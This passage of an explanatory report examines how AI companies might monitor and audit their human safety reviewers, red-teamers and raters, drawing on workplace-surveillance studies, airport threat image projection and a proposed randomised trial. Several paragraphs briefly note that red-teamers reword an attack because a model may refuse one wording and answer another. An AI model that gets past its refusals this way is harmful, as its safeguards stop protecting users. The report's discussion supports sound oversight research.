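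Their fears were reasonable. Almog rehired some workers to evaluate others and tied the evaluators' pay to the accuracy of the people they were paired with. The evaluators still penalised reliance on AI. Three extra switches to the AI's answer hurt a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer. Suppose one worker switches 36 times and gets 80 answers out of 100 right, while another switches 24 times and gets 77 right. The first makes three fewer mistakes, but the 12 extra switches hurt their rating more than four mistakes would, so evaluators would prefer the less accurate worker.

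Almog also studied what workers feared others would infer from their AI use. Workers could choose whether public feedback on their Upwork profiles would emphasise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback would also disclose their AI use, the share choosing confidence more than doubled. AI safety reviewers may well feel the same pressure, since companies employ them specifically for their independent judgement.

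Whether this pressure is harmful depends on how accurate the AI monitor is. Suppose a safety reviewer's first verdict differs from the monitor's in 100 cases, and one of the two must be right each time. If the monitor is right in 80 of them, a reviewer who switches to its verdict ten fewer times, without getting better at choosing when to switch, makes about six more mistakes. If the monitor is right in only 30, the same change prevents about four mistakes. Visibility could therefore help reviewers who trust a poor monitor too much, but harm the work of those whose monitor is more accurate than they are.

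The radiologists and the freelancers responded in opposite directions, but both groups seem to have protected themselves from what the likely reader of the record would hold against them. A radiologist who overrides the AI leaves evidence that could look terrible if the AI was right about that patient. A freelancer's evaluator saw only a total, not individual cases, and that total might suggest a lack of confidence.

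A company could reduce the problem by logging the reviewer's verdict before showing them the AI's, then using planted cases with known answers to score any changes. A reviewer who switches 30 times and corrects a mistake in 25 of those cases is using the AI well. Another who switches ten times and spoils six correct answers is relying on it badly, but would look more independent if the company only counted switches.

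### What people who oversee agents do now

Anyone studying new records of agent oversight would have to interpret habits that people have already formed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 developers who use AI agents to write software. Most were heavy users, and 12 worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers, so other overseers may behave differently.

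The developers oversaw the agent in at least four ways: they set limits before it started, planned the work with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result. They found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers describe this oversight as efficient rather than perfect. Relying on tests this way is risky, because other studies have found agent-written code that passes its tests but doesn't work.

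A log of only the final review would be a poor measure of how careful these developers are. Someone who spent an hour planning the task and restricting what the agent could touch might reasonably approve the result quickly, but would look less careful in the log than a colleague who set no limits and then scrolled through the code for ten minutes.

Approval rates have a similar problem. Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful. A careful overseer who refuses 18 of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses ten others has an approval rate of 97.2%. Someone who refuses 28 requests at random has the same rate, but will probably stop no more than one harmful action. An overseer who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%, less than three percentage points above the careful overseer's.

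Requiring people to check every item may not help either. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of experts in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or to concentrate on borderline grades.

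An audit that rewarded participants for opening every item would have pushed them back towards the method they thought worked worst. But their impressions don't measure the errors they caught, and an overseer who looks only for known weaknesses will miss new ones. A sensible compromise would be to let overseers choose most of the items they check and have the software pick the rest at random.

Faas and colleagues draw on work by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. Of these, accountability can mainly improve motivation. It doesn't help an overseer who has only 15 seconds to decide, can't understand the code or has no authority to stop the agent. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the ability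 to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control.

### What a record is worth after something goes wrong

A detailed log can be useful even if it makes nobody more careful. Suppose a user discovers that a newly released model will explain how to make a dangerous chemical. The red-teamers may never have tested that subject. They may have tested it, but the model refused because they worded the request differently. Or they may have reported the problem, and the company released the model anyway. Each possibility calls for a different response, and the session logs could show which one happened, unless the red-teamers did some of the work outside the logged tool.

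If a safety reviewer recommended escalating a conversation and a manager decided against it, a log of only the final decision might lead investigators to blame the wrong person. A better log would include the recommendation, the manager's decision, both people's reasons and the policy in force at the time. It would also need to be kept for a long time, because investigations often begin long after the decision, possibly after the six months for which the AI Act requires deployers to keep their systems' logs.

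Such a log could also deter some carelessness in advance, even if it is read only after something goes wrong, like police footage that supervisors retrieve only after a complaint. Suppose that skipping a check saves a reviewer $10 worth of effort, and that one skipped check in 2,000 causes a serious harm, leading to an investigation that costs the reviewer a job worth $60,000. The expected cost of skipping is then $30, so in theory the log deters it. If the chance is one in 20,000, the expected cost falls to $3, which is less than the $10 saved, and the log no longer deters skipping. In practice, reviewers are unlikely to know the actual probability. They may ignore the risk for years, then greatly overestimate it after a colleague loses a job.

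People who know they could be investigated may also be less willing to record their doubts. A reviewer who is unsure about a case might close it with a standard phrase, because a recorded doubt would look worse later than no doubt. The log would then be less useful as evidence, and the next reviewer would get no warning.

Investigators who know how a case ended can easily misread the log. Suppose reviewers see 20,000 equally worrying conversations a year, and two of the users go on to commit violence. A reviewer who closes one of these conversations will turn out to be right 9,999 times out of 10,000. But after an attack, investigators will see in the log that a reviewer saw a warning and did nothing. Closing the case may still have been a mistake, if the possible harm was serious enough to justify thousands of false alarms. To find out, investigators should also read a random sample of similar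 conversations that ended harmlessly. If other reviewers closed those too, the fault probably lies with the company's escalation threshold, which disciplining one reviewer won't fix.

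## How do monitored workers game the record, and what does monitoring cost?

Employers have monitored staff electronically for decades, so there is far more research on call centres and offices than on AI review. On average, monitored workers perform no better than other workers, and they are slightly more stressed. Some also learn to produce a good record without doing the work, which has become easier now that a chatbot can write the reasons for a decision.

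### What monitoring does on average

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 233 results from 70 separate samples and expressed each as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The last two columns of the table convert the correlations into shares of people, assuming equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored workers and scores that follow a bell curve.

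| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring (95% interval) | Monitored workers above the overall average | Unmonitored workers above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 50% | 50% |
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 54% | 46% |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | 46% | 54% |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or wasting resources | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | 54% | 46% |

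Even at the top of the interval for performance, only 51% of monitored workers would be above average, compared with 49% of unmonitored workers. The result was the same for quality of work as for quantity, which matters because diligence is about quality.

Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and performance varies around this average with a standard deviation of 0.10 across studies, so in most settings it probably lies between −0.21 and 0.19. At the top of that range, about 58% of monitored workers would perform above average, compared with 42% of the others, a difference many employers would pay for. At the bottom, the figures would be roughly reversed. An AI company therefore has no good reason to expect monitoring to improve its reviewers' work, but it can't assume that monitoring will have no effect.

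The link with counterproductive behaviour is hard to interpret because all but one of those studies took place in real workplaces, where existing misbehaviour may have led employers to monitor staff more closely. Monitoring could also provoke misbehaviour. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) discusses evidence that electronic surveillance triggers reactance, an urge to resist a perceived loss of freedom, and that people who feel it report stronger intentions to behave badly at work.

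The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in field studies but zero in laboratory studies. Laboratory tasks may be too short and unimportant to cause stress. In one study, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But the field studies were concentrated in call centres, where the work may be stressful for other reasons.

### Does it matter how employers monitor?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) compared different kinds of monitoring across 73 samples. In this early version of the analysis, monitored people did slightly better at their main tasks, with a correlation of 0.11. The final version, published in 2022, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

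The early version suggested that the employer's stated purpose mattered. The correlation between monitoring and task performance was 0.20 when employers gave a safety or administrative reason, a category that includes police body cameras. It was 0.08 when they wanted to appraise performance, and −0.05 when they gave no reason. But the intervals overlap, and Siegel and colleagues found a slightly better result for monitoring without a stated purpose (0.03) than for monitoring meant to maintain performance (−0.04). Siegel, König and Jörg later surveyed blue-collar workers at 29 German organisations for *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*. More heavily monitored workers were more stressed, whether they thought the purpose was to control them or to help them develop.

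The evidence that workers dislike intrusive or secretive monitoring is better. Ravid and colleagues classed monitoring as more invasive if it covered more of what people did, singled out individuals, or gave them less control over it. More invasive monitoring was associated with worse attitudes (−0.17) and worse performance (−0.22), although the performance figure came from only six samples and its interval almost reached zero. Workers who knew more about how their employer monitored them had better attitudes (0.24). Too few studies measured task performance to show whether openness also improved the work.

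Feedback may also make monitoring more stressful and lower job satisfaction. Siegel and colleagues found that when workers received feedback from a monitoring system, monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction. Without feedback, neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. Performance was slightly better with feedback (0.05), but this could easily be due to chance. These comparisons are between different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the differences. Still, a company that sends its reviewers their missed cases should find out whether they see this as help or as more surveillance.

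Some studies do find that monitored people work better. In *The Invisible Eye?*, a paper on electronic monitoring in call centres, more frequent assessment was associated with better call quality. This tests frequent audits more than recording alone, and supervisors who assess staff often may also help them in other ways. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in China and found that monitoring was associated with better performance, partly because monitored employees were more confident in their abilities. But confident employees may simply have viewed the monitoring more favourably.

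An average effect near zero could also come from opposite reactions that cancel out. Liu et al. tested this in an online experiment, a workplace survey and a ten-day diary study. Monitored employees were more likely to feel that their employer treated them as objects. Some became hostile and worked worse, while others tried to solve the problem and worked better. Employees who had negotiated their own opportunities for training and development were more likely to respond constructively. If this is right, an AI company that looks only at its reviewers' average performance could miss that monitoring improved some reviewers' work and worsened others'.

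In *The algorithmic management paradox*, Lu (2026) reviews research on software that allocates and evaluates work, and argues that researchers should ask which part of a worker's autonomy the software affects and what kind of performance results. This distinction would matter for AI safety reviewers, because a tool that sets the order of the queue may do little harm, while one that sets how long to spend on each case could stop a reviewer from following up a suspicion.

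### Supplying what earns points

Gaming is one reason monitored work can look better without improving. The simplest way to game the record is to supply whatever feature the employer scores. The American broadcaster NPR reported that some police officers told researchers they did this with the software that scored their explanations.

This kind of gaming does the most harm when the scored feature is useful only as a sign of something else. If a company scores safety reviewers on how often they quote from the transcript, a reviewer can copy the first alarming sentence without reading the rest. Once quotations earn points, they are no longer good evidence that the reviewer read the case.

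### Keeping the keyboard busy

Workers can also fake activity. A detective in Durham, England, held down a key on his laptop to appear to be working from home. According to HR Grapevine's *'Tactics to deceive'* (2025), he did this 38 times over 12 days and spent 45 of his 85 logged-in hours pretending to work. A misconduct hearing ruled that the force would have dismissed him if he hadn't already resigned.

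The detailed log he tried to game also exposed him, because it showed long periods with only single keystrokes. A simpler record of whether his computer was active would have counted those hours as work. More detailed logging can therefore defeat crude gaming, at least until people find a more convincing way to imitate work.

Other employers have found similar cases. In 2025 Greater Manchester Police placed 26 officers, staff and contractors under formal investigation after a months-long operation to find abnormal keystrokes. The force withdrew their permission to work from home and said their managers would face more scrutiny. Wells Fargo, an American bank, dismissed more than a dozen employees in its wealth-management business after reviewing allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for 'Simulation of Keyboard Activity'*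 (2024).

These cases don't show how common the practice is. Greater Manchester Police had not dismissed anyone for it before 2025, but perhaps only because nobody had looked. Investigators are also more likely to catch someone who leaves an object on a key than someone whose software moves the mouse at irregular intervals.

Keystrokes are a particularly poor measure of AI review, because a careful reviewer may spend 20 minutes reading a long transcript and hardly touch the keyboard, while a careless one clicks through 30 cases. If a company treats an idle keyboard as a sign of laziness, even careful reviewers have a reason to fake activity.

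### A complete file instead of a careful check

A worker can also fill in the record instead of doing the job it is supposed to describe. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026) studied delivery drivers who entered false remarks about parcels. The researchers estimated that an additional false remark reduced productivity by 1.6% the next day, even though it let the driver move on to easier deliveries. They calculated that this would mean 24,000 fewer successful deliveries out of 1.5 million a day.

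The estimate depends heavily on the method. A simpler analysis found no relationship between a driver's false remarks and the next day's deliveries. The loss appeared only when the researchers used coworkers' false remarks as an instrumental variable for the driver's own. This method assumes that coworkers' false remarks affect a driver's deliveries only through the driver's own false remarks, which is doubtful if coworkers leave parcels that someone else must deliver.

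A false entry is probably easier to discover in delivery than in AI review, because the customer still wants the parcel and may complain.

Financial auditors, who check companies' accounts, face a subtler temptation to game the record. Since the early 2000s, a US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, has inspected their work. Inspectors see mainly what is in the audit file, so an auditor short of time has a reason to perfect the file instead of thinking harder about a suspicious figure.

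Even so, inspection seems to change more than paperwork. Some countries kept American inspectors out, so a 2016 study by the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors who were open to inspection with those who weren't, all working for foreign companies listed in the United States. He found that auditors open to inspection more often warned that a company might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

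This is encouraging for AI companies because auditors, like safety reviewers, check other people's work, and here inspectors checked theirs. But countries that admitted the inspectors may have differed from the others in other ways. Auditors could also have issued more warnings out of defensiveness, like a safety reviewer who escalates everything. Defensiveness is a weaker explanation for the fall in signs of manipulation, so that fall is better evidence that inspected auditors did more careful work.

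### Hiding a better method

Workers sometimes hide their methods because those methods work better than the official procedure. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a Chinese factory that was then the world's second-largest maker of mobile phones. Managers could see clearly across the production floor, and screens and whiteboards displayed each line's output. Three Chinese-born students took jobs on the lines without telling their coworkers about the study, and made about 800 hours of observations during the first month.

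Experienced workers soon taught the students an official way to do each job, for use when a manager was nearby, and a faster way. For example, workers were supposed to attach each barcode label to a cover and fit the cover to a circuit board before scanning the label. They preferred to scan the labels while they were still lined up on the roll. One student estimated that this made applying the labels at least four times faster. Production lines slowed down when managers watched.

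Workers also adjusted the numbers. One line's whiteboard always showed that it had hit its hourly target exactly, although the students noticed that real output varied. The worker responsible for the whiteboard said that managers would come over and complain if the figures didn't match, and that the line always made enough by the end of the day. The suggestion boxes stayed empty. Workers thought explaining a better method would take too long and managers would want data the workers didn't have.

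Pay doesn't explain the behaviour, because the workers earned a flat rate for each shift. Bernstein then ran a five-month field experiment and found that giving groups of workers slightly more privacy produced a significant and lasting improvement in their line's performance.

The study doesn't show that all hidden shortcuts are good. Some workers cut the fingertips off their protective gloves, and some inspected two phones at once. They considered this harmless, but people usually think that about their own shortcuts. A factory can also test the finished phone, whereas an AI company may never discover a harm that its reviewers missed. Giving reviewers privacy is therefore riskier than giving it to factory workers, unless the AI company has another way to measure results.

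AI safety reviewers might still have useful methods to hide. One may have learned to read a transcript backwards from the agent's last action because that exposes harmful behaviour sooner. If the company's software treats scrolling from top to bottom as normal, the reviewer may add a pointless scroll for the log and never tell anyone about the better method. The company could avoid this by letting reviewers choose their own methods and using seeded cases to see which methods catch the most faults.

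### What chatbots can fake

If a company counts the attempts in a red-teaming log, red-teamers have an incentive to look busy. A red-teamer can ask a chatbot to reword one attack 200 times and send every version. This may occasionally be worthwhile, since a model sometimes refuses one wording and answers another. But someone who spent the day on eight different attacks, changing each in response to what the model did, may have tested far more. An auditor could group near-identical attempts and check whether the red-teamer followed up on partial successes.

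Timing raters can encourage them to idle. A minimum viewing time removes some of the benefit of skipping, because a careless rater must still wait, but a rater at home can fill the wait with other paid work. For example, a rater who is supposed to spend three minutes on each item could open items from two companies side by side and guess at both. Each company's log would show three minutes per item, and the rater would earn twice as much.

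A written rationale used to be harder to fake, because a reviewer had to read at least some of the case to invent a plausible reason. Now a reviewer can paste the case into a chatbot and ask it to justify whichever verdict they prefer. The table shows how this could affect an audit, using hypothetical figures in which 80% of reviewers are careful.

| | Before chatbots | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
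| Careful reviewers who give a specific reason | 95% | 95% |
| Careless reviewers who give a specific reason | 20% | 90% |
| Chance that someone who gives a specific reason was careful | 95% | 81% |
| Chance that someone who gives a vague reason was careless | 80% | 33% |

A specific reason used to be good evidence that a reviewer was careful, but now that chatbots can write one, it barely raises the auditor's estimate above the initial 80%. Vague reasons become misleading, because two-thirds of them now come from careful reviewers who write badly. An auditor who kept punishing vague writing would mostly punish careful reviewers and give them a reason to use a chatbot too.

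Some careful reviewers write in a second language and may use a chatbot to tidy up reasons they worked out themselves. The company could allow this and keep their original notes alongside the final version. It could also pick a few cases each week and ask the reviewer to explain them in conversation soon after the review. This would take more time than reading rationales, but a reviewer who never opened the case would find it much harder to answer unexpected questions about it.

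### Why employers monitor anyway

Employers also monitor workers for reasons other than making them more diligent. Siegel and colleagues list protecting trade secrets, avoiding legal liability, keeping staff safe and helping them develop, as well as maintaining productivity. Supporters also argue that monitoring makes appraisals fairer, since a manager with data relies less on impressions.

An AI company might also have its own reasons to monitor reviewers. Red-teamers may have access to an unreleased model that competitors would like to copy. Raters who work from home may bill for hours they didn't work or let someone else use their account. A log could help with these problems even if it doesn't affect how carefully reviewers read.

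The reasons employers give may not match how they use the software. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario accepts that surveillance can serve safety, training and cybersecurity, but thinks a disproportionate amount of it is meant to control workers and raise productivity. A company should be able to protect a secret model by controlling access to it, without counting its reviewers' keystrokes.

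### xAI's tutors

In July 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI told its AI tutors, who help train its chatbot Grok, to install a tracking program called Hubstaff. Tutors without a company laptop were supposed to install it on their own computers. Hubstaff can record which applications and websites someone uses, take screenshots, and measure keyboard and mouse activity.

Stephens (2025) reports in *Musk's AI firm U-turns on personal device monitoring policy* that the order provoked a backlash and at least one employee threatened to resign. Business Insider, which broke the story, reported that xAI then let tutors who had requested a company laptop wait until it arrived before installing the program. This was only a partial retreat, because xAI would still monitor these tutors on their company laptops.

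The choice of computer matters, though. A personal laptop may hold family photographs, medical letters and messages to a union, and other people in the household may use it. Even if the program runs only during working hours, a screenshot can capture a private message that pops up. An employer can avoid much of this by providing the computers its reviewers use.

xAI was not unusual in monitoring this kind of work. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* says that people who label data and rate models for Meta and other companies work under surveillance similar to that of Facebook's content moderators, who could lose their jobs over a few errors in a week.

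### What the recorder picks up by accident

In 2026 Meta began recording how its US employees used their work laptops. RTÉ describes software that captures mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and periodic screenshots across hundreds of websites. The employees couldn't opt out, and some worried that the software would capture passwords, health information or their immigration status.

Meta monitored these employees to collect examples of how people use computers, so that it could train AI agents to do the same, not to make the employees more careful. AI safety reviewers might reasonably worry that their logs will be used to train AI agents too. A detailed record of how a skilled reviewer investigates a case would be useful for training a program to replace that reviewer, which gives the reviewer a reason to keep their best methods out of the log. A company could promise not to use audit logs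 for training, but reviewers would have to trust it to keep that promise.

Recordings can also leak. In 2025 researchers at the news site Cybernews found more than 21 million screenshots from WorkComposer, an employee-monitoring program, in unprotected online storage. Such screenshots can expose information about customers as well as employees.

A leak from an AI company's review logs could be worse. A safety reviewer's screen may show a user's conversation about suicide. A red-teamer's log may contain a working method for getting dangerous instructions out of a model, as well as the instructions themselves. The most complete logs would therefore do the most harm if they leaked. A company could reduce the risk by storing a reference to each case instead of a screenshot, encrypting records of successful attacks, and deleting any screenshots once the audit is over. It would have to weigh early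 deletion against the chance that a later investigation will need those records.

### Legal limits

How much an employer may record depends heavily on where the worker is. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires employers to have a lawful reason for collecting personal data and to collect no more than they need.

Regulators have applied these rules to the kind of software AI companies might use. In December 2024 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined a property company €40,000, partly for using a program that took regular screenshots of employees' computers and counted time without keyboard or mouse activity as idle. CNIL pointed out that people may be working during those periods, for example in a meeting or on the phone. Such a program could also count reviewers as idle while they are reading.

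The EU's Platform Work Directive also sets rules for digital labour platforms, which organise paid work through an app or website. It bars them from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting personal data while someone isn't working. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. The rules could protect raters who find work through a platform from automatic dismissal after a failed audit, but might not cover raters who work directly for an AI company as employees.

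In Germany, employers must involve the works council, a body that represents employees, before introducing a monitoring system, and the council can block some changes. Similar consultation could help an AI company as well as its staff, because reviewers may be able to explain which measures would misrepresent their work. But it might not make monitoring less stressful. Siegel, König and Jörg expected influential works councils to weaken the link between monitoring and stress, and found no such effect.

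Many other countries offer less protection. Altiorem's *AI-driven intrusive surveillance and loss of autonomy at work* summarises a report by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, that found no comprehensive legislation specifically on AI-related changes in the workplace. AI companies often recruit raters from many countries, so raters doing the same job may have very different rights over their logs.

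### Stress and dissent

The average increase in stress is small, but it could matter more for people who already spend their days reading about violence or abuse. Monitoring could also be expensive if it makes reviewers quit. If it led four more of a company's 100 trained safety reviewers to leave each year, and replacing each one cost $15,000, the company would lose $60,000 a year, or $600 per reviewer. It would have to weigh this loss against the value of any extra faults the reviewers caught because of monitoring.

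Monitoring might also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with their employer, which is sometimes part of their job. A red-teamer may think a model isn't ready for release, or a safety reviewer may think the threshold for escalating threats is too high. If their employer uses the log of their work to set their pay, they may keep quiet.

There is little direct evidence on whether monitoring discourages people from speaking up, but who can see the log seems to matter. FAU's *Article published* (2025) summarises a study by Wolff, Niessen and colleagues in which 886 people responded to descriptions of hypothetical monitored workplaces. When managers had access to the data, people were more anxious about being evaluated, felt that their privacy was invaded more, and were less accepting of the monitoring. The summary doesn't mention any measure of whether they would speak up. Still, people who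 are anxious about their manager's judgment are probably less likely to tell that manager the company is making a mistake.

The employees at xAI and Meta objected to being monitored, so monitoring doesn't silence everyone. But they had colleagues who felt the same way, and a lone reviewer may find it harder to question a product launch. The most frightened employees would also have stayed quiet, so the complaints can't show how many people kept their views to themselves.

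A company could reduce the risk by giving the full logs to a separate audit team and telling managers only the results they need, such as how a reviewer did on seeded cases. But this might make managers less involved, and some of the police evidence suggests that supervisors' involvement helps reduce bad conduct. The company could also give reviewers a way to raise concerns that bypasses both their manager and the audit team, and keep those messages out of the records it uses to judge their work.

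## How could a company test whether recording its reviewers works?

A company could randomly assign some of its safety reviewers to detailed logging, keep the rest on its existing system, and compare how many planted faults each group caught. It could mostly avoid the problems in the earlier studies.

### Keep the score separate from the log

Several of those studies used measures that recording could change even if the work did not improve, such as officers' own reports of force or scores from the software that coached them. A company would make the same mistake if it judged recorded reviewers by their time per case or their written reasons.

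Seeded cases avoid this problem because the company knows the right answer before the reviewer opens the case. It needs only the reviewer's verdict, which the software already stores for every reviewer.

Liu and colleagues list tasks with known answers as one of the existing ways to check annotators. To check raters who judge preferences, the company would have to use pairs in which one answer contains a definite error, such as a wrong dose limit. These pairs test whether a rater notices errors, but not whether the rater reports their own preferences honestly.

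### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded cases for more than twenty years. Their system, threat image projection, inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes messages that tell screeners whether they found a projected threat, missed one, or raised an alarm about something else. At many European airports, screeners who miss too many projected threats must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

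One purpose of the system is to keep screeners alert. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) confirmed this effect with screeners in a laboratory. A safety reviewer with a long queue of harmless cases probably has the same problem.

The best evidence that planting targets helps comes from sonar. *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding* (Mackie, Wylie and Smith, 1994) tested adding artificial signals to operators' displays and giving them feedback. In four experiments, people detected targets markedly faster and spent more time watching the display. A fifth experiment confirmed the benefit with trained operators. False alarms rose modestly. Having more signals to find didn't explain all of the benefit, so feedback probably mattered too.

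In a trial of recording, the company should therefore seed every group's queue at the same rate. If only the recorded reviewers got seeded cases, the company couldn't tell whether the log or the seeding had made them more alert. It should also keep seeding after the trial, because reviewers might catch fewer faults without it.

Screeners' scores on planted threats partly predict how well they detect real ones. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only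 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for planted threats. An AI company should likewise expect scores on planted cases to show which reviewers are better, but to overstate how many real faults reviewers catch.

### Can people recognise a planted case?

Reviewers can sometimes recognize planted test cases. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with fake threats inserted. About 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. One example from the interviews was a gun lying on top of a small purse, which is an unrealistic place to hide it. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray, but only 8% of images of bags.

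The flaws seem to make little difference to screeners' scores. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), a follow-up with 83 other screeners, found that threats were easier to spot when they lay at an odd angle to the objects around them. Threats that appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, were no easier to spot. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

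That estimate doesn't account for screeners remembering the images. Average scores rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, but they couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, so some could have stayed in use for a long time.

A harmful action pasted into a real transcript might stand out, like the gun on the purse, because the writing style changes or a date doesn't fit. It would be safer to build whole cases in advance from old incidents and show each one to a reviewer only once. Before the trial, the company could mix 100 seeded cases with 100 real ones and ask people outside the trial to guess which are which. Random guesses would usually be between 43% and 57% correct, so a higher score would mean that the seeded cases are too easy to spot.

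### How many cases does it take to judge one reviewer?

Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90% of seeded faults and a careless one 60%. If each case is independent, the chance that someone with catch rate p catches exactly k of n cases is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. Adding up the chances for every score below the pass mark gives the share of reviewers who fail.

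| Test | Careful reviewers who fail (catch 90%) | Middling reviewers who fail (catch 80%) | Careless reviewers who fail (catch 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cases, pass mark 16 | 4% | 37% | 95% |
| 5 cases, pass mark 4 | 8% | 26% | 66% |

If the test has five cases, a third of careless reviewers pass. Twenty cases separate the two extremes well, but if a company repeated the test every month, a careful reviewer would still have about a 41% chance of failing at least once a year. A single failure therefore justifies looking at a reviewer's work but not dismissing them.

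The gap between real reviewers may also be much smaller than the gap between 90% and 60%. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. Reaching 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough comparison, took about 100 projected threats per screener. In the last half-year it took 189, because most screeners scored so highly that their results barely differed. Researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.9 in that last half-year would have taken 728 threats, more than any screener saw.

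By the same formula, 20 cases would give a reliability of only about 0.3 among people as similar as those screeners. But a trial compares group averages, in which much of the luck cancels out, so it doesn't have to judge individuals.

### Separate logging, audit and feedback

The Brazilian police programmes combined recording with review, but a company could separate their effects by using four groups.

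| Group | What the company does | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | Stores decisions and times, as before | | |
| Logging alone | Also records what reviewers open and read, but nobody routinely checks it | Existing system | The effect of being recorded |
| Logging with audit | An auditor checks 10% of cases and reports skipped checks to a manager | Logging alone | Mostly deterrence |
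| Logging with feedback | An auditor checks 10% of cases and sends missed faults privately to the reviewer | Logging alone | Mostly learning |

The company should tell reviewers truthfully what happens in their group. If people in the second group believe that a manager reads their logs, the trial will measure the effect of that belief. All four groups should know that their queues contain test cases. Feedback should be based on ordinary cases, because reviewers who learned the answers to test cases might start to recognise them, as officers learned what earned a high score from Truleo.

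If the feedback group did better, its reviewers may have learned from the feedback or just been motivated by it. Diaz and Hancock, in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, note that feedback helps people who watch for rare signals, but that it isn't clear why. To distinguish learning from motivation, the company could look at which faults reviewers got better at catching. If feedback on missed privacy breaches improved only the detection of privacy breaches, learning would be the more likely explanation.

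All reviewers should take part, because volunteers may respond better to recording than others. The software should also assign cases without regard to which group a reviewer is in, just as the dispatchers in Santa Catarina didn't know who had a camera.

### How many reviewers does the trial need?

Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80%. It uses the usual 5% significance threshold and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. If cases are independent, each group needs

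(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290 seeded cases.

The first bracket combines the 5% threshold and the 80% power, and the second measures how much chance affects individual cases. The denominator is the square of the difference the company hopes to find, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

Cases seen by the same reviewer aren't independent, because a reviewer who misses one fault is more likely to miss another. If each reviewer sees m cases and the correlation between results from the same reviewer is ρ (rho), the company has to multiply the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With 20 cases per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each group then needs about 570 cases, or 29 reviewers.

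| Seeded cases per reviewer | Reviewers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5 | 70 |
| 10 | 43 |
| 20 | 29 |
| 40 | 22 |
| 100 | 18 |

Adding more cases per reviewer helps less and less. Even with unlimited cases, the company would need 15 reviewers per group, because it would still be comparing a small number of people.

The correlation of 0.05 is a guess. The airport's reliability figures imply about 0.02, which would reduce the requirement to 21 reviewers, but those screeners had all passed the same selection and training. If some of a company's reviewers caught 90% and the others caught 60%, the correlation would be about 0.1 and each group would need more than 40 reviewers.

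A company could run a pilot so that it can base the size and length of the full trial on measurements instead of a guess. Yokum and colleagues did this with police body cameras, running a pilot in two of Washington's police districts before the full trial. In most districts, they then paired officers by characteristics such as length of service and past use of force, and randomly gave one officer in each pair a camera. An AI company could pair reviewers by their scores in the pilot, so that neither group starts with most of the good reviewers.

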